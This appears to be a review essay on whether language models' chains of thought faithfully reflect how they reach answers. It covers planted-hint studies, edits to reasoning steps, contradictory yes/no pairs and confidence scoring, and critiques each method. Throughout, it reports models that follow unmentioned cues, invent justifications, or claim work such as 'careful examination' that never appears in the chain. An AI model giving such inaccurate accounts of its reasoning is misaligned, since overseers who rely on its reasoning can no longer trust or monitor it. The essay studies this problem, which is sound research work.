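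Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how these factors led to it. It may omit computations that made no important difference. They list four conditions: each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the chain leaves out no important cause, and the logic is sound. They first describe soundness as optional, since a model can reason badly, but then call all four conditions necessary. Soundness has to be optional, because otherwise an accurate account of bad reasoning would count as unfaithful.

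### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked that position afterwards and never mentioned the pattern. They gave detailed reasons for wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent.

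Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, and their score was

acknowledgement rate = (answers changed by a hint that the model mentions) / (answers changed by a hint)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

If the chain of thought in this test doesn't mention the hint, that is strong evidence that the chain is incomplete, provided that the hint changed the answer. It is uncertain whether it did, because a model's answer can also change when the same question is asked again. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 12 of 100 questions, but would have switched on 3 of those 12 if asked again without the hint. If it mentions the hint in 6 of the 12 cases, the measured rate of mentioning it is 50 percent. If all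 6 are among the 9 answers that the hint changed, the true rate is 67 percent.

Even if a model mentions the hint, the rest of its chain of thought may be unfaithful. It could admit that it saw a professor's suggestion and claim to have checked it independently when it had only copied it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given a certain answer before, and supposedly leaked information. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged their supposed earlier answer least often, in 35.5 percent of cases, and the professor's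 opinion in 53.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

These rates also depend on the method used to judge whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and two of them agreed on the professor hints barely more often than expected by chance. Small differences between models' rates are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

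One figure per model can also hide large differences between kinds of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A tester who used only harmful hints would have concluded that the model almost always acknowledges hints in its reasoning.

A follow-up paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the thinking text with the final answer that a user reads. In 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases, words related to the hint appeared only in the thinking text. They appeared in both places in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent and only in the final answer in 0.5 percent. GPT-OSS-120B used these words in 93 percent of its thinking texts but never in a final answer. A tester who reads only the final answers of such a model would miss nearly all the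 evidence.

The difference between the two texts is probably real, but the exact figures are doubtful. Young searched for words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which also occur in ordinary reasoning, and a thinking text of thousands of tokens has many more chances to contain one. Young calls the search conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also overcount. The follow-up also treated every wrong answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, which would include mistakes the model would have made anyway.

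### Changing the reasoning itself

Hint tests change the question, whereas Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed too. This is an intervention, the second of the three causal levels. Observing that good reasoning goes with right answers doesn't show that the answers depend on the reasoning, because a model that understands a question may produce both independently.

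| Test | What the tester does | Telling result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the chain off and asks for the answer | Same answer: the rest wasn't needed | Whether the model carried out the same steps internally |
| Inserted error | Makes one step wrong and lets the model continue | Wrong answer: the step can affect it | Whether a right answer means the model ignored the step or repaired it |
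| Paraphrase | Rewrites the steps in other words | Different answer: the exact wording mattered | Whether an unchanged answer depended on the steps at all |
| Filler | Replaces the steps with meaningless text | Same answer: the content wasn't needed | Whether the model used the content when it was there |

In the early-answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model probably wrote the second half post hoc, after the answer was settled. But they point out that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. Someone who knows at once that a shop closed on Sunday can still give the true reason for knowing it. Conversely, reasoning that changes the answer may leave out something else that influenced it.

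*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when their initial belief was strong, but their reasoning was more often unfaithful when that belief was weak. Using unchanged answers to identify unfaithful reasoning can therefore pick out the wrong questions.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran this test on newer models. Each model answered 100 school mathematics problems with reasoning, then again with only the final number. Mehta scored a chain as faithful if the two answers differed. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54, DeepSeek-v3.2 0.44, Claude Opus 4.5 0.27 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.26. This measure gives a perfect score to a model that can solve the problems only with written reasoning, whatever that reasoning says, and zero to a model that can solve them either way.

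Some of the results also suggest a technical fault. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one, Claude's score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. The score is an average over individual chains, and sampling more of them can't change what happens in each one. One possible cause is that the program failed to read some of the short answers and counted them as different, and therefore as faithful. The reported accuracy is suspicious too. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved 78 percent of the problems from a single chain, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B solved 86.5 percent of problems from the same collection in another 2026 study.

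### How difficulty changes the part that reasoning plays

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model follows an error in its reasoning. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The change could be a wrong number, a reversed conclusion or a confident assertion of a wrong answer. The first column of percentages shows the model's ordinary accuracy on each set of questions, and the other two show what happened after the change.

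| Questions | Ordinary accuracy | Still right | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 96.1 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8 | 77.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9 | 59.1 | 40.9 |

The change led to a wrong answer more often when the questions were harder for the model. This was also true within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. The share of wrong answers there ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. A reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 followed errors less often, with smaller differences between tasks.

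Judging by Jia and Mu's own figures, the kind of error seems to matter more than they estimate. They attribute 98.8 percent of the variation they could explain to difficulty and 0.8 percent to the kind of error. But in multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, wrong numbers led to wrong answers 64.5 percent of the time, while errors expressed in words did so about 19 to 24 percent of the time on a group of tasks that included the same arithmetic.

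Some wrong answers may have nothing to do with the inserted error. A model may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong on the next attempt, especially if the question is hard. However, words from the inserted step reappeared more often when the answer was wrong, which suggests that the model was using the step. Letting the model continue from an unchanged chain would show how many errors to expect without the inserted error.

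Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that on easy tasks "the model ignores its own reasoning". If a chain contains "4 boxes of 6 pens make 24 pens" followed by "24 − 5 = 19", and the tester changes 19 to 17, a model that continues with 19 may have recalculated it from the previous line, which is also part of its reasoning. The experiment also can't reliably distinguish silent recovery from open correction, because the share of recoveries counted as silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on the instructions given to the model that classified the results. The main comparison is more reliable, since two human annotators agreed completely on which cases counted as errors the model had followed.

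The result about hard tasks shows that a written step can change the answer, which is one condition of faithfulness, but not that the model's original chain included everything that mattered. Jia and Mu accept this limit and claim only to measure how strongly the text constrains the answer.

### Answering yes to both questions

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints or editing chains. They asked models questions such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and separately asked the same questions with the places swapped. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, each time with an argument that looked sensible.

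The test used 4,834 pairs about 29 properties, including dates of birth, the length of films and the location of towns. The researchers chose fairly obscure people, places and works, checked the facts against at least two web sources, and required a minimum difference between the two values. They sampled ten chains for each question so that one unlucky answer wouldn't be enough for a pair to count.

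The table shows the share of unfaithful pairs reported by MATS, the research programme that supported the work, and roughly how many pairs that is.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 630 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 340 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 105 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% | 2 |

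This is a consistency test, like the earlier one on birth dates, because the two questions cannot logically have the same answer. Reading the two chains together also makes it a test of faithfulness. If the model had reached both answers by comparing the cities' areas, swapping the cities would have changed the answer. The answer stayed at "yes", so some other factor must have affected it, and neither chain mentions that factor. Arcuschin and colleagues think it is a tendency to favour yes or no for certain kinds of question, and they call the behaviour implicit post-hoc rationalization.

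Ignorance alone wouldn't produce this pattern. A model that guessed each city's area anew for each answer would say yes to each question about half the time, not nearly always. But ignorance may contribute, because a slight preference for yes may decide the answer when a model is pressed to answer a question it can't settle. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a model that could think for up to 1,024 tokens with one that could think for up to 64,000. The first answered "unknown" at least once on 27.1 percent of the questions, the second on only 6.5 percent. About 80 percent of the second model's unfaithful pairs included a question that the first had answered with "unknown" at least once.

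A model might also recall different facts depending on how the question is phrased. It could recall a larger area for Lota whenever Lota comes first, base its answer on the recalled numbers and report the comparison faithfully. The preference would then have affected which numbers it recalled, and the chain would be incomplete rather than invented. In the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed in a median of 52 percent of these pairs. Different recall can't explain the median of 18 percent in which the facts stayed the same and the model changed its argument, for example by applying a different standard to the second question.

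Arcuschin and colleagues also asked whether one place was smaller than the other, which helps distinguish between two biases. A model biased toward "yes" should say yes to the "smaller" questions too, while a model that assigns larger numbers to whichever place comes first should say yes to both "larger" questions and no to both "smaller" ones.

Ambiguous questions are the most serious problem for the low rates at the bottom of the table. After the researchers removed ambiguous questions in five rounds, the rates fell from 3.2–19.6 percent to 0.04–13.5 percent. They estimate that about 2 percent of the final data is still ambiguous, which would be nearly 100 pairs, while the four best models each have 24 or fewer unfaithful pairs. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are sometimes unfaithful is therefore much stronger than the evidence that none of the models is entirely faithful.

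Parcalabescu and Frank argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. Likewise, a contradictory pair shows that the stated reasons can't fully explain both answers, but it doesn't identify the internal process that produced them. Arcuschin and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Cox, who could predict a model's answers from its internal activations before it had written any explanation.

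### When a model needs its reasoning

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, responded to the hint studies in August 2025 by arguing that reasoning is more informative when a model can't do a task without it. In Young's summary, METR also argued that thinking text can be informative even when it is unfaithful. A hint such as "the answer is C" takes no work to use, so a model can follow it without mentioning it. If the hint were a long calculation whose result pointed to C, a model that couldn't do the calculation internally would have to write it out.

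Jia and Mu's results fit this argument, since changes to the chain mattered most on the tasks that were hardest for the model. The argument also helps a tester decide which chains to take seriously. A model can answer "Are cats mammals?" without reasoning, so its chain may contribute nothing to the answer. If a model can work out a patient's chance of recovery only when it writes a chain, at least some of that chain must affect the answer.

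But a necessary chain can still contain unfaithful sentences. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested six models on 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for students. One problem asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then correctly stated that no n greater than 1 works, but said it had concluded this "after careful examination", which appears nowhere in the chain.

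Such leaps tended to recur on the same problems. Shortcuts appeared in 65 percent of new chains sampled for problems where a model had already taken an illogical shortcut, compared with 18.8 percent in general. The reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than their ordinary counterparts. The proof in the Claude example is arguably unfaithful as well as incorrect, because the output describes work as done without showing it. A reader therefore can't tell how the model actually ruled out larger values of n.

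Barez and colleagues argue, more sceptically, that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's answer unless other evidence confirms it. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers involving chains of thought, and 21.7 percent relied on the chains as an account of how the model worked. The figure was 40 percent among medical papers, but there were only 35 of these.

The two positions are compatible. METR claims that chains of thought contain useful information, and Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using them for communication and monitoring. A chain can help predict when a model will go wrong without fully explaining why, but people running these tests often want the full explanation.

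### Why two answers conflict

Reading a model's reasoning can suggest why it contradicted itself, but can't establish the reason. Suppose a model tells the buyer of the house with the leaking roof that the seller's silence was deception, and tells the seller that it wasn't. In one chain, the model argues that leaving out an important fact misleads people, and in the other that only false statements deceive. The model might represent two moral outlooks, or it might simply be agreeing with whoever asked, and the two chains could look exactly the same in either case. Evaluators can separate these explanations by changing only the person who asks and repeating the test enough times to measure random variation.

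Consistent answers leave a similar doubt about whether the stated principle produced them. A model may state that deception is always wrong and then condemn it in all ten test cases, but a model that tends to call any questionable act wrong would give the same answers. The tester needs cases where the principle and the tendency lead to different answers, such as an act that looks dubious but deceives nobody.

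Counterfactual simulatability is one way to measure whether a model's explanation reflects what drives its answers. A person reads the model's explanation of one answer and predicts its answer to a different question. If the explanation is faithful, these predictions should be better than predictions made without it. People can use the method without agreeing on which moral answer is right, but they need new questions for which common opinion alone wouldn't predict the model's answers.

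Training for consistency could make this problem harder to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalising models that give the same answer to both versions of a reversed question. This might remove the preference for "yes", but it might also teach a model to give compatible answers while still inventing its explanations. Researchers would then no longer have the contradictions that showed the explanations were invented.

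### Reasoning changes what the test measures

Asking a model to explain its answers can change those answers. A tester who collects short answers first and then asks for reasons may get reasons for an answer the model wouldn't have given if it had reasoned first. In CRTBench, step-by-step prompting barely changed the number of consistent question families, but the families that passed may have been different ones. Results with and without reasoning therefore belong in separate columns, and a chain of thought can be evidence only about the answer that followed it.

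The same applies when a model discusses several values before deciding. The discussion shows that the model can describe those values, but not that they affected its decision. One can test whether they did by removing a value from the discussion and letting the model continue. If it decides the same way whichever value is missing, the discussion probably made little difference.

### Correct derivations

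In the example of the 1,000 patients, a model should compare 70 with 60 percent and recommend the treatment. Even if it writes out this calculation without error, it may have recommended the treatment because the drug's name is familiar. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, demonstrated the general problem with small networks that they trained themselves. The networks solved problems such as

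2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

in an arithmetic where numbers start again from 0 after 96, so that −1 becomes 96. A network can calculate the last number from the middle expression or directly from the first. If it makes no mistakes, both methods produce the same text.

Changing the middle step from 18 to 20 shows whether a network uses it. A network that uses the step now answers 1, while one that skips it still answers 96. Networks learned to use the middle step when few of those steps in their training data contained errors, and to skip it above a certain error rate. Reading the steps could not have distinguished the two kinds of network, and the same logic applies to language models, although they are far more complex.

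For the treatment question, a tester could change the result in the chain to 60 against 70 percent and see whether the recommendation reverses. This test alone may be unclear, because a model that corrects the error would keep its recommendation. The paired question, in which the same table calls for the opposite recommendation, avoids this problem. A model that answers both correctly has used the difference between them in some way, regardless of what it wrote in its chain.

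### Confidence and the reasons given for it

A model can also be more confident than its reasons justify. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, describe a model answering a question about animals whose young hatch from eggs. It correctly chose the swallow with nearly 100 percent confidence, but wrote that bats lay eggs too. A calibration score wouldn't reflect the faulty reasoning, since the answer was right.

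Xiong and colleagues had another language model rate how well the reasoning supported the chosen answer, on a scale from 0 to 1 and without seeing the correct answer. With Cᵢ as the confidence in answer i and Qᵢ as this rating, their measure is

alignment error = (1/N) Σᵢ |Cᵢ − Qᵢ|

If a model is 95 percent confident and its reasons score 0.60, the gap between confidence and support is 0.35. Models were then trained with a reward for correct answers and well-supported confidence, and a penalty where confidence exceeded support.

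This worked best by the paper's own measure, alignment error, for Gemma 2 9B on medical exam questions, where the error fell from 18.3 to 6.0 percent. But the model got only 55.6 percent of the answers right, and its calibration error was still 42.2 percent. Its reasons were rated 94.5 percent on average. Even if the reasons for every correct answer were rated 100 percent, those for the wrong answers must have averaged at least 87 percent. The model's confidence agreed with the ratings of its reasons because both were high, including when the answer was wrong.

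Xiong and colleagues added to the problem by measuring confidence as the probability of the chosen option after the model had written its reasoning. Michael and colleagues pointed out that this tends to inflate the probability.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that reasons can look supportive without reflecting how the model decided. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tried to measure the difference. They identified the earlier steps that logically support each later step or the answer, and estimated how much the model also relied on other steps:

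unfaithful share = information from other steps / information from all earlier steps

Answers that relied more on other steps tended to be more uncertain, but this reliance was only weakly related to whether they were right. The model's stated reasons may therefore be least reliable when it is unsure and a user most wants to know why. The measure covers only the text, so it can't detect a cause the model never wrote down.

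### Comparing answers alone

Tests that score only a model's answers avoid these objections, because their results don't depend on whether its stated reasoning is faithful. If a model answers yes to both "Is Lota larger than Buffalo?" and "Is Buffalo larger than Lota?", at least one answer is wrong, whatever reasoning it gives. Whether a Dutch book is possible depends only on the stated probabilities, and a calibration score depends only on those probabilities and the outcomes.

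However, such tests can reveal a fault but not its cause. To find the cause, a tester has to change one thing at a time, and the chain of thought can help in choosing what to change. If a model mentions the user's job in one of two conflicting chains, the tester can change the job and ask again. But a tester should also vary things that no chain mentions, such as the order of the options, because models in the hint studies often followed cues that they didn't mention.
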